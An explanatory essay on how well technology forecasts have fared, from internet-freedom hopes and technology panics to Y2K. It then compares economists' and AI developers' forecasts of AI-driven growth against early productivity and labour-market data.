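Clinton was right that the internet would grow in China. The country had nine million internet addresses when he spoke, and more than a billion people there are now online. Yet Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) ranks China and Myanmar as the world's worst environments for internet freedom. The Chinese government used the technology that was supposed to weaken it to control people in new ways. It built the Great Firewall, a filtering system, and a Chinese company has exported the underlying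 technology to other governments, including Myanmar's. The government has also required people to register for internet services under their real names since at least 2012, according to Vesteinsson's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026).

The protests of the Arab Spring, which began in late 2010, revived the hope. Protesters in Egypt used social media to help organize the demonstrations that brought down President Hosni Mubarak in February 2011. Freedom House, an American pro-democracy organization, recalls widespread optimism when it launched its yearly survey of internet freedom that year. Since then, Egypt, Pakistan, Russia, Turkey and Venezuela have had the five steepest declines in the survey, and all five governments tightened their control in response to challenges to their rule. Protesters had been quicker to see what the new tools could do, but the police could learn too,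 and they could read the same posts that told thousands of people where to meet.

The global average fell for the fifteenth year in a row in 2025, when conditions worsened in 27 of 72 countries and improved in 17. It fell again in 2026, though the survey covered only 38 countries that year. Vesteinsson describes an internet shutdown in Iran that cut most people off for about 88 days, and costly "Internet Pro" packages for Iranians who agreed to surveillance.

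These scores measure how free people are online, not how the internet has affected freedom in general. A government may censor heavily because the internet threatens it, as Clinton argued about China. Protesters also sometimes win despite censorship. In July 2024 the government of Bangladesh cut off mobile internet for 11 days and blocked many social media platforms, but a student-led uprising drove it from power the next month. The country then had the survey's largest improvement two years in a row.

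Studies link digital media to both good and bad political effects. For *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, published in 2023, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and three colleagues reviewed 496 articles. They found that people who used digital media tended to participate more in politics and consume more information. Researchers often observed these benefits in autocracies and emerging democracies. The review also found links with lower trust, more populism and more polarization. The University of Bristol's *New international study concludes digital media can fuel polarisation and populism* notes that such changes can destabilize established democracies. Much of this evidence is correlational, so some of the distrust may have other causes.

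Reagan and Clinton were therefore partly right about how the internet would help people living under authoritarian governments. They underestimated how well those governments would respond, and they didn't expect harm to democracies like their own. A few people came closer. John Naisbitt told Wired in 1994 that "as the world becomes more universal, it also becomes more tribal," a line Kelly reprinted in *Predicting the Present* (2026). But Kelly's collection contains dozens of lines from the magazine, including a forecast that more than one in ten bus, train and plane passengers would wear head-mounted displays within five years, and a reader in 1994 had no easy way of knowing which to believe.

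### Technology panics

Pessimists have also often been wrong about whether an effect is good or bad. In 1941 the pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and she compared them to chronic alcoholics. Americans owned about 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940, so radio had been almost unknown when these children's parents were young. Many parents today would be glad to have their children listen to a radio play instead of using their phones.

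*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) uses this example to describe a four-stage cycle. A new technology becomes popular, and people start to worry about what it does to children. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, because they treat each technology as unrelated to the last and have no shared theory to build on. Before they can reach useful conclusions, another technology arrives and the worry moves to it. The cycle is named after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll the same boulder up a hill forever.

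Some fears fade because people adapt. Parents make rules about a new device, schools teach children how to use it, and the children grow up to regard it as ordinary. Protzko and Schooler, in *What I Didn't Grow Up With Is Dangerous*, study how personal experience affects which technologies people see as a threat to the young. A forecaster who assumes that people won't change their habits in response to a new device will overestimate the harm. Orben also blames technological determinism, the belief that technology changes society and that society has little power to change it. Utopians and pessimists both hold this belief, which helps explain why early accounts of the internet were often either glowing or terrifying.

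The current worry about social media or AI companions can still be correct even if it resembles past panics. Protzko and Schooler explicitly make no claim about whether any technology is harmful. People may stop worrying because the danger was imaginary, because they learned to manage it, or because they got used to the damage. In 1935 one expert on children listed the car, the telephone and the cheap paperback among the inventions that had alarmed parents. Parents got used to all three, but cars still kill tens of thousands of Americans a year.

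Lists of past panics have the same selection bias as lists of failed predictions. Writers include the fears that now look silly, such as the 18th-century alarm about novels, and leave out the fears that proved justified, such as those about cigarettes and asbestos, because people don't call a justified fear a panic. If a fair count found nine out of ten fears groundless, that would be a good reason to doubt the next one at first, but direct evidence about the new technology should soon count for more.

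Orben does not think researchers should ignore such fears. She and a colleague have since warned, the University of Cambridge reports, that science moves too slowly for governments to hold technology companies to account. Governments are now acting without waiting for the research. Australia banned social media accounts for children under 16 in December 2025, and companies had deleted about five million accounts by March 2026. In one early survey, 85% of children under 16 said they were still using the platforms.

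Such a ban also has side effects, and its overall effects are as uncertain as those of the technology. Age checks often require a scan of the user's face or identity card, and Vesteinsson reports that a breach at a contractor for the chat service Discord may have exposed 70,000 photos of identity documents. A bill in Turkey, which routinely imprisons people for what they post, would tie every social media account to a government identity system.

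### Warnings that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a warning about a technological danger may help prevent what it predicts and then look mistaken. This may have happened with some of the energy forecasts of the 1970s.

In the 1990s, many computer programs stored years as two digits to save memory, and programmers realized these programs would treat 2000 as 1900. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1960 would subtract 60 from 00 and get minus 60. Companies and governments spent years finding and correcting the faulty code, which the US Commerce Department estimated cost about $100 billion in the United States alone. Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and many people decided the danger had been a myth.

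That quiet day was poor evidence for either side, because it was likely whether the danger had been real or imaginary. Suppose someone had thought the two equally likely, and believed that repairs would prevent a real disaster nine times out of ten. After a quiet New Year, their estimate of the chance that the danger had been real should fall only from 50% to 47%, since 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.50) = 0.47.

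Places that made fewer repairs offer better evidence. Italy, Russia and South Korea prepared much less than the United States but had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the American money was wasted. Defenders of the repairs reply that many such countries depended less on old computer systems and used software that suppliers had already corrected. Some uncorrected systems did fail, including a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, that miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. As a result, 154 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a child with Down syndrome. The fault could therefore do serious harm, but the predictions that civilization would break down have much less support, because the less prepared countries should have come closer to breakdown than they did.

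Biologists faced a similar question in the 1970s, when they learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape and spread cancer. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked laboratories around the world to pause the riskiest experiments. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California the following February. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years.

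Nobody has traced an epidemic to this research. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it and thought the scientists had alarmed the public over nothing. Supporters of Asilomar reply that nobody knew in 1975 how the research would turn out, and that the meeting helped the work continue with public consent.

This dispute is easier to settle than the one about computers, because scientists tested the danger directly. In 1979 a US government team reported putting the DNA of a mouse tumor virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The virus was far less infectious in this form than on its own, so Watson was probably right that the danger was small. But he couldn't have shown this in 1974, and a short pause did little harm compared with what some scientists feared.

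A reassuring forecast can also make itself wrong. If an expert persuades a factory's managers that a chemical is harmless, they may stop taking the precautions that kept it harmless. A useful forecast of harm or safety therefore has to specify how people are expected to respond. For example, a programmer can test the claim "Payroll systems will fail if nobody corrects them" by setting a spare computer's clock forward.

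### Has technology always worked out well?

Optimists often answer warnings about a new technology by pointing out that earlier ones turned out well. There is a lot of truth in this. Keynes thought that living standards had barely changed overall between 2000 BC and 1700, and had then risen about fourfold in Europe and the United States by 1930. Growth since then has added several times as much again. Nearly half of children once died before adulthood, but fewer than one in twenty now die before five. These gains have reached poor people too. Children in the world's poorest countries are now more likely to survive than American children were in 1900. Some inventions, such as vaccines, almost immediately helped most of the people who received them.

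Whether a technology's social effects look good or bad depends partly on the period examined. In Allen's figures, British real wages were about two and a half times as high in 1900 as in 1780 (1.12 × 2.23 = 2.5), close to the rise in output per worker. Workers therefore shared in the progress over the full 120 years, though they mostly missed out before 1840. The benefits of farming took far longer to arrive. In many places, the skeletons of early farmers are shorter and show more disease than those of the hunter-gatherers before them. Farming eventually made cities and modern medicine possible, but that didn't help people who lived 8,000 years earlier. People deciding whether to welcome a technology may reasonably care about its effects within their own and their children's lifetimes.

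Whether a technology's effects look good also depends on whose lives are considered. Allen and Crafts argue about British workers, but British mills spun cotton that enslaved people grew in the United States. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 quickly separated the fibers from the seeds, which made it highly profitable to grow short-staple cotton across much of the American South. The number of enslaved people in the country rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860. Millions of families benefited from the cheap cloth that the gin helped provide, but the gin also gave slaveholders a strong reason to expand slavery. A rise in average income doesn't show that the people they enslaved were better off.

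People also credit technology for good outcomes that depended on restraining it. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) replaced toxic gases in refrigerators from about 1930 and seemed clearly safer. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Scientists reported a large hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut CFC production. Refrigeration turned out well only because chemists raised the alarm and governments listened, so past successes like this one are a poor reason to ignore the next such warning.

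Finally, only people who survived a technology's effects can look back and judge them. The children who died in Manchester's slums never got to judge industrialization. The problem is worse for dangers that could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to record the failure. Every history of technology therefore comes from a world where humanity survived, however large or small the risks were.

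Even without that complication, a good record can be weak evidence of safety. If the chance of a full-scale nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years would be 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. If the yearly risk were 0.1%, the chance of avoiding one would be about 92%. Eighty years without such a war would therefore favor the lower estimate by only about two to one, even though the yearly risks differ tenfold.

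Past experience is a better guide to accidents that happen often and leave witnesses. Regulators have learned a great deal about the safety of cars and medicines from millions of journeys and prescriptions, and most technologies are more like these than like nuclear weapons. Optimists who rely on the historical record need to explain why a new technology is like cars and medicines, while pessimists who set the record aside need to explain how the technology could do irreversible harm before anyone could correct it.

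## How economists and AI developers reach opposite growth forecasts

People who agree that AI will do more good than harm can still disagree about how much good it will do. Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). An economy that grows by 2% a year, roughly the current American rate, is 22% larger after ten years, while one that grows by 30% a year reaches almost fourteen times its original size.

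The low forecasts come mostly from economists and the high ones mostly from people who work on AI. But economists also disagree with each other, sometimes while using the same equation.

### One formula, two answers

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu proposed a simple way to estimate what AI will do for total factor productivity:

TFP gain over ten years = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving

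Two months later, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) used the same formula in *AI and Growth* and got a result ten times as large.

Each half of the formula has two parts. AI affects a task only if it can do the task or speed it up, and if a company would save money by using it. The average cost saving is the labor cost that AI saves on such a task, multiplied by labor's share of the value produced. If AI cuts labor costs by 30% and labor accounts for half of the value, the total cost falls by 15%. The MIT Stone Center sets the two papers' inputs side by side:

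| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI could help with | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where using AI would pay | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labor cost saved on each task | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labor's share of value | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

The last row comes from multiplying the four inputs:

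Acemoglu: 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

Aghion and Bunel: 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.0684

Acemoglu then lowers his figure to a little over half a percent, because the early experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn and he expects smaller savings on harder ones.

The largest cause of the gap is the share of tasks that AI could help with. If Acemoglu had used 60% for this share and changed nothing else, his estimate would have been 2.0%. Changing only the share of tasks where using AI is profitable would have given 1.4%, and changing only the cost saving would have given 1.0%. On a logarithmic scale, which suits inputs that are multiplied together, these three account for 47%, 33% and 17% of the gap.

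Acemoglu's 20% comes from a 2023 study of which tasks a language model could greatly speed up. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from a study of the abilities each job requires, which found that AI overlaps with far more of them. They admit that the 60% isn't a share of GDP but treat it as one, assuming that the affected tasks aren't concentrated in a few industries. The 20% is based on language models much weaker than today's. The 60% probably includes many tasks unlike the writing, programming and customer service in the experiments, so it is risky to assume that AI will save 40% on all of them.

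Acemoglu's 23% is harder to defend because using it in a ten-year forecast assumes that AI won't get cheaper. The figure comes from a study of computer vision, which found that, at the prices of the time, American companies would save money by using AI in only 23% of the vision tasks it could do. Aghion and Bunel start from the same study but assume computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50% within a decade. If costs fell by 50% a year, the share would reach about 80%.

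To estimate the cost saving, Acemoglu averaged the results of experiments with customer service staff and professional writers. Aghion and Bunel added an experiment in which programmers became 56% more productive, although Acemoglu had reason to doubt that such a narrow exercise resembled a programmer's normal work. Both papers treat a productivity gain as an equal percentage cut in labor costs, which slightly overstates the saving. A worker who produces 40% more per hour costs 29% less per unit (1 − 1/1.4 = 0.29).

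The same formula can produce even larger numbers. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published three scenarios in a 2026 paper whose authors include the economists Anton Korinek and Charles Jones. The modest scenario uses inputs close to Acemoglu's and yields a TFP gain of 0.7% over six years. In the extreme scenario, AI can help with half of all tasks, people use it in 60% of the cases where it could help, and it more than doubles productivity when they do. TFP then rises by 13.4% over six years.

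Acemoglu's result is therefore small because of his inputs. But the formula also omits new products and new kinds of tasks, which could matter more than any of the four inputs. It counts only savings on work that people already do. A forecaster who had used it for electricity in 1900 would have counted cheaper lighting and factory power, but not radio.

It also omits research. Cheaper office work raises output once, and growth returns to normal after everyone has adopted the new method. Faster discovery could raise growth for as long as it continues. An extra half a percentage point of growth a year would raise output by 16% after thirty years, more than twice the gain Aghion and Bunel estimate. They call their estimate a possible lower bound for this reason, though they add that ideas still need testing. If an AI system proposes millions of new materials, laboratories still have to make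 them. Aghion and Bunel also say their estimate could be too high because a few large companies control much of the data and computing power that AI needs, and could keep out competitors.

As a check, Aghion and Bunel compare AI with earlier technologies. AI would add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it matched electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 if it matched computers in the United States after 1995. They expect this boost soon, because electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity and machine learning became prominent in the 1990s. That timing depends heavily on the starting date. If they had counted from the 1950s, when AI research began, the same reasoning would have predicted a boom in the 1980s.

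### What happens when some tasks become free

The formula is an approximation that works best for small savings. For large savings, a forecaster needs to know whether the economy can replace expensive tasks with cheap ones. Free architectural drawings, for example, would make a house cheaper, but they can't replace the work of laying bricks.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one task can replace another. When it is above one, people can largely replace expensive tasks with cheap ones, so unlimited output of some tasks makes total output unlimited. When it is below one, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks "weak links" because total output stays finite even when output of some of them is infinite.

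Suppose an economy has many equally important tasks and produces one unit of each. With an elasticity of 0.5, Jones and Tonetti's production function simplifies to:

total output = 1 ÷ (average of 1 ÷ the output of each task)

At the start, every task's output is 1, so total output is also 1. Suppose AI can then do half of the tasks in unlimited amounts, while the same people keep doing the other half. For the tasks AI does, 1 ÷ output falls to zero, and for the rest it stays at 1. The average across all tasks is 0.5, so total output is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. If AI can do 90% of the tasks in unlimited amounts, the average is 0.1 and total output is 10.

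Making half of all tasks free therefore at most doubles output, and making 90% free at most multiplies it by ten. If this takes ten years, growth averages about 7% a year in the first case and 26% in the second. Most of the gain comes well before the tasks are free. If output of half the tasks rises tenfold, total output reaches 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.82 times its original level, so further improvement in those tasks can add only another 10%.

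These limits assume that workers stay in their current tasks. If everyone whose task became free moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, output would rise fourfold with half of the tasks free and a hundredfold with 90% free. Over ten years, those increases would mean growth of about 15% and 58% a year. An accountant can't become an electrician in a week, so the lower limits are probably a better guide to sudden automation than to slow automation.

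The limits depend even more on the elasticity. At 0.2, if workers again stay in their current tasks, making half of all tasks free raises output by only 19%, and making 90% free raises it by 78%. At 0.8, making half of all tasks free would multiply output by sixteen. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation by Charles Jones in which GDP also rises by 19% if AI replaces all cognitive labor, which he takes to be half of the economy's inputs. Nobody has measured the elasticity well for the tasks that AI might take over. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for a related quantity, the elasticity between capital and labor.

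Jones and Tonetti also tested the idea of weak links against American history. Machines have improved at least five percentage points a year faster than workers have, so the economy gains whenever a task moves from people to machines. They calculate that if companies had automated no further tasks after 1950, private business would have had essentially no growth in total factor productivity from then until 2023. Machines would have kept getting better at the tasks they already did, but the tasks left to people would have held back overall growth.

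When Jones and Tonetti run their model forward, growth speeds up only gradually, even though the model lets machines automate research as well as production. Output per person is 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been with steady growth, and 19% higher in 2060. Jones and Tonetti also try three assumptions about the distant future. In one, people keep a few tasks forever, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve. In another, machines take over every task and income becomes infinite in a finite time. The third lies in between. The three paths look very similar for the first 75 years, so an observer couldn't tell from slow growth in the 2030s which one the economy was on.

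The weakest part of this work is the measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks companies had automated and when. They warned in January 2026 that their numbers would probably change, and in a later version they call the measurement "heroic". Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, treats their paper as a good example of why the two camps fail to communicate. One reason to doubt the slow acceleration is that Jones and Tonetti take the pace of automation from decades when machines did very little research on their own. If AI changes how people find ideas, that pace could be a poor guide.

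The research group Epoch AI reached a very different result with GATE, a model of how investment in computing leads to automation and growth. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in the model can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks. This surprised the people who built the model, but it could still be consistent with bottlenecks that limit how far output can rise without limiting how fast it gets there. In the example above, making 30% of tasks free raises output by at most 43% if workers stay put (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43). An economy growing by 20% a year would use up that gain in two years, so to keep growing it would have to go on automating tasks very quickly or move its workers.

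### From 0.07 points to 30%

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) collected more than a dozen estimates and their assumptions. Some of the estimates come from the investment bank Goldman Sachs, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Others come from academic papers by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek and by Korinek and Suh.

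| Forecast | Annual growth | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points extra | AI affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton | 0.15 points extra | Using AI pays in 23% of the tasks it could do; no new products |
| IMF, for Europe | 0.2 points extra | Acemoglu's method, over five years |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points extra | AI can replace up to a quarter of current work, and most companies adopt it |
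| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 2.8 points extra | Cognitive workers become 30% more productive, and innovation speeds up |
| Korinek and Suh | about 18% in total | AI can do every task within 20 years |
| Epoch AI's GATE | about 30% in total | Enormous investment in computing, and most tasks automated within two decades |

Some of these figures are for TFP, some for output per worker and some for GDP, and they cover different regions, so small differences between them mean little. The differences between the top and bottom of the table are too large for that to explain, and arise mainly because the forecasters asked different questions. Acemoglu estimated what AI of roughly the current kind would do if businesses adopted it where it was profitable. Korinek and Suh asked what would happen if AI could do everything. Korinek, an economist, co-wrote three papers whose results range from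 a fraction of a percentage point to 18% a year.

The agreement among the low forecasts is also weaker evidence than it looks. The IMF and the European Central Bank both used Acemoglu's framework. Like Acemoglu, the IMF and Penn Wharton used the 23% from the study of computer vision, so if that number is too low, all three estimates would be too low as well. Higher forecasts can share a source too. The Bank for International Settlements based its forecast on an extra 1.5 points of productivity growth, which it took from Goldman Sachs and from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek.

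Economists at the OECD estimated AI's effect on individual industries and added up the results. In 2024 they estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, now put the gain at up to 0.9 points, with the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services and the smallest in manual work. They allow for the Baumol effect, in which industries with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of spending and hold back average growth, but it makes only a limited difference over a decade.

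GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, has written that he doesn't expect the paper's 30% growth figure to come true in the United States over the next ten years. The model also implied that the world should have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, which is close to a year of American output. Actual investment was a small fraction of that, so either investors made an extraordinary mistake or the model omits things they worry about.

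Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could raise annual growth to roughly 10% to 15%. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* says it could reach 30% or more in the coming decade. The basic argument for these forecasts is that AI can remove the shortage of workers. If a country doubles its machines and buildings but not its workforce, and capital earns 40% of income, output rises by only about 32% (2^0.4 = 1.32). If computers can do the work of people, the country can double its workforce too by building more computers. Output then doubles, and it more than doubles if some of the new AI workers make discoveries.

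Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) expect AI to accelerate growth for three reasons: companies can expand an AI workforce by investing in it, that workforce can grow very fast, and output would jump if automation happened quickly. They consider nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules out growth ten times faster than today's. This conclusion is weaker than a forecast, because someone can accept it and still think such growth is unlikely.

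Anthropic doesn't treat Amodei's figure as the normal case in its own scenarios. It describes growth of 2.4% a year as modest, 5.4% as substantial and 15.4% as extreme. In the extreme scenario, unemployment is 12%, and 18% among cognitive workers, according to Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). The gain in total factor productivity in that scenario averages about two percentage points a year, so it can explain only part of the growth.

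In the same article, the economist Diane Coyle objects that nearly all such studies are about what AI will let companies produce, and few cover what people will want to buy. A company that can write a hundred times as many reports gains nothing if its customers don't want to read them. Her objection is a good reason to doubt that cheaper office work alone could produce 15% growth, but it is weaker for AI that invents treatments or builds houses, because people want more of both.

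Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth of 4% to 5% a year a more reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years. They believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, and they show that this can produce explosive growth in a standard textbook model. But they think several conditions would have to hold together. Automation would have to be fast and reach the whole economy. People would have to keep spending on what machines make, instead of shifting their money to personal services or scarce resources such as land. Companies would need customers and a reason to invest. AI-driven cyberattacks would have to do little damage, and AI would have to automate research.

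This list may be too demanding. Their textbook model reaches double-digit growth for a while only by replacing workers with machines, which suggests that automated research would help but may not be essential. Still, the other conditions are substantial, and falling short on any one of them could keep growth in single digits.

Moll and Imas also recommend considering how rich a country will be before considering how fast it will grow. Becoming twice as rich in fifteen years, which sounds dramatic, takes growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% would make people ten times as rich in that time and a hundred times as rich in thirty years. The exercise helps in judging both high and low forecasts, because even 4.7%, which sounds cautious, would be more than twice the current rate.

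Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to allow for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100% a year. But the phrase doesn't specify how long each doubling takes, and two doublings in a decade would require only about 15% a year.

They have bet that growth in American GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. The bet tests the most extreme forecasts, but it can't show whether their own baseline is right, because they would also win if growth reached 12%.

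Famous forecasts may also make the two professions seem further apart than they are. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 survey, covered academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median forecast in all five groups was that the American economy would grow by 2.5% a year, somewhat above the usual official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. All five groups also expected AI to become much more capable by 2030. The median AI company employee's growth forecast is therefore closer to the economists' than to Amodei's, at least for the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the economists still gave a 14% chance to exceptionally rapid AI progress, in which they thought growth and inequality could rise sharply and many people could leave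 the workforce.

### Why debate has not closed the gap

The gap is much wider for the rest of the century. One question in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. The median superforecaster initially gave this a 5% chance, and the median AI expert gave it 25%. After months of discussion, the experts' median was still 25%, but the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5%. The ratio between the medians doubled even though the organizers had offered rewards for predicting the other group's answers, which gave participants a reason to understand the opposing arguments.

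Because the participants may have had too many questions to think about, the organizers recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI for a longer exercise, called an adversarial collaboration. Over two months, each spent 20 to 80 hours learning the other side's arguments and had to summarize them to that side's satisfaction, but their forecasts didn't converge either.

Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) attributes the disagreement to weak arguments on both sides, including the side of its author, who is skeptical of explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, produces runaway growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts the assumptions. When evidence is weak, people should stay close to their initial beliefs, which come from a lifetime of experience that has almost nothing to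 do with AI.

A probability of 2.5% means odds of 1 to 39, and 25% means odds of 1 to 3. By Bayes's rule, a superforecaster would move from 2.5% to 25% only on evidence thirteen times as likely to appear if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. Evidence only one and a half times as likely would raise the superforecaster's estimate to 3.7% and an expert's from 25% to 33%, so the two would still be far apart even though both had reasoned correctly.

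This explains why the experts stayed at 25%, but not why the superforecasters halved their estimate. The superforecasters may have expected better arguments from the experts and taken the lack of them as evidence, or they may have influenced each other, since they had first talked only among themselves. We can't tell which from the medians alone.

The starting beliefs depend partly on how much history a person considers. In Asterisk Magazine's *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, Tamay Besiroglu argued that acceleration is close to a historical norm. Farming societies probably grew much faster than hunter-gatherers had, and industrial economies grow much faster than farming ones did. He added that countries catching up with richer ones have had double-digit growth many times. Catch-up growth is a weak precedent, because those countries could copy existing technology, while AI would have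 to raise growth in the leading countries, which have nobody to copy. The older accelerations are more relevant, but there have been only two, and the one that came with farming took thousands of years.

Economists usually start from the past century or so, for which they have far better data than for earlier periods. Growth in rich countries was fairly steady over that time, which justifies their doubts about most predictions of a sudden boom. But no machine in that period could do most human work, so the data can't show how one would affect growth. Matt Clancy, Besiroglu's opponent in the debate, made the related point that people should trust an economic model's simplifications less the further they take the model from the conditions it was built to explain.

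## What AI has done to work, output and daily life so far, against the forecasts

Some forecasts about AI can already be checked, though nobody can yet settle the argument about growth over the rest of the century. Most of the evidence on these shorter-term forecasts dates from after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and millions of people began using generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request).

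### Productivity and prices

In 2023, Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth. It expected a measurable effect from 2027, according to Tom's Guide's *AI contributed 'basically zero' to the US economy last year*. Anthropic's researchers estimated 1.8 points a year in November 2025 and lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 a few months later. BMO, a Canadian bank, reports that most private-sector economists expect 0.1 to 0.3 points. Acemoglu forecasts about 0.07.

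Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew by 2.1% in 2025, according to official figures in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. It grew by 2.1% again over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth averaged about 1.4% a year from 2015 to 2019. If AI caused the whole increase of 0.7 points, its effect would fall between the optimists' and the skeptics' forecasts.

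Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports one quarter's growth as a yearly rate. Output per hour rose by about 0.9% in those three months. Quarterly rates also vary a lot, and fell from 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.8% in the next.

AI probably caused only a small part of the increase in productivity. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far, and attribute most of the pickup to causes that predate generative AI. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* suggests that tighter immigration policy also contributed, by removing many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. Suppose 90 workers each produce 100 units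 and ten each produce 50, for an average of 95. If two of the ten leave, the average rises by about 1%, although nobody has become more productive.

Investment can raise output per hour without raising TFP. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that sorts the past into periods of fast and slow growth. With data to the end of 2025, the model gave a 57% chance that the economy was in a fast period based on output per hour, but only 21% based on TFP. The two measures also diverged in about 1996, early in the computer boom, when the model would also have given an uncertain result. That is a fair reason not to rule out a boom now, but it is only one precedent, and the article doesn't examine whether similar splits have occurred without a boom following.

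Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, found that productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but that this explains little of the national pickup in productivity growth. If AI were already raising productivity across the economy, the gains should be spread over many industries, but a few account for most of them. The Kansas City Fed (2026), where both researchers work, reports that the weakest industries, which together produce about 64% of U.S. value added, contributed nothing on balance.

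*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Over 80% said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment in the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year.

These statistics can't confirm an effect as small as the one Acemoglu forecasts. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of average productivity growth in the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, largely because it had counted too many hours of work. That correction was about three times the yearly effect Acemoglu predicts. Several years of growth well above 3% would be strong evidence against his forecast, but a few more years near 2% would be consistent with both his forecast and considerably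 higher ones.

AI's effect on prices has so far been the opposite of what some optimists expected. Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, used to say that AI could let the economy grow faster without more inflation. But technology companies planned to invest about $667 billion in 2026, much of it in data centers, and this has pushed up the price of memory chips and other parts. Carollo and colleagues found the effect large enough to raise overall inflation. AI could still lower prices once the data centers are running. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that in November Warsh spoke of faster growth and the risk of job losses and a stock market fall, but not of inflation. Macroeconomists in Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) expect growth to continue, and think a collapse in AI spending is the most likely cause of the next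 recession.

Higher output per hour has not yet made the average employee better off either. Wages are rising more slowly than prices, according to Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026).

### Jobs for young workers

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Huang has dismissed talk of AI reducing jobs. Goldman Sachs takes a middle position, expecting AI eventually to displace 6% to 7% of American workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that the bank found only a small and statistically insignificant link between AI adoption and the job market so far.

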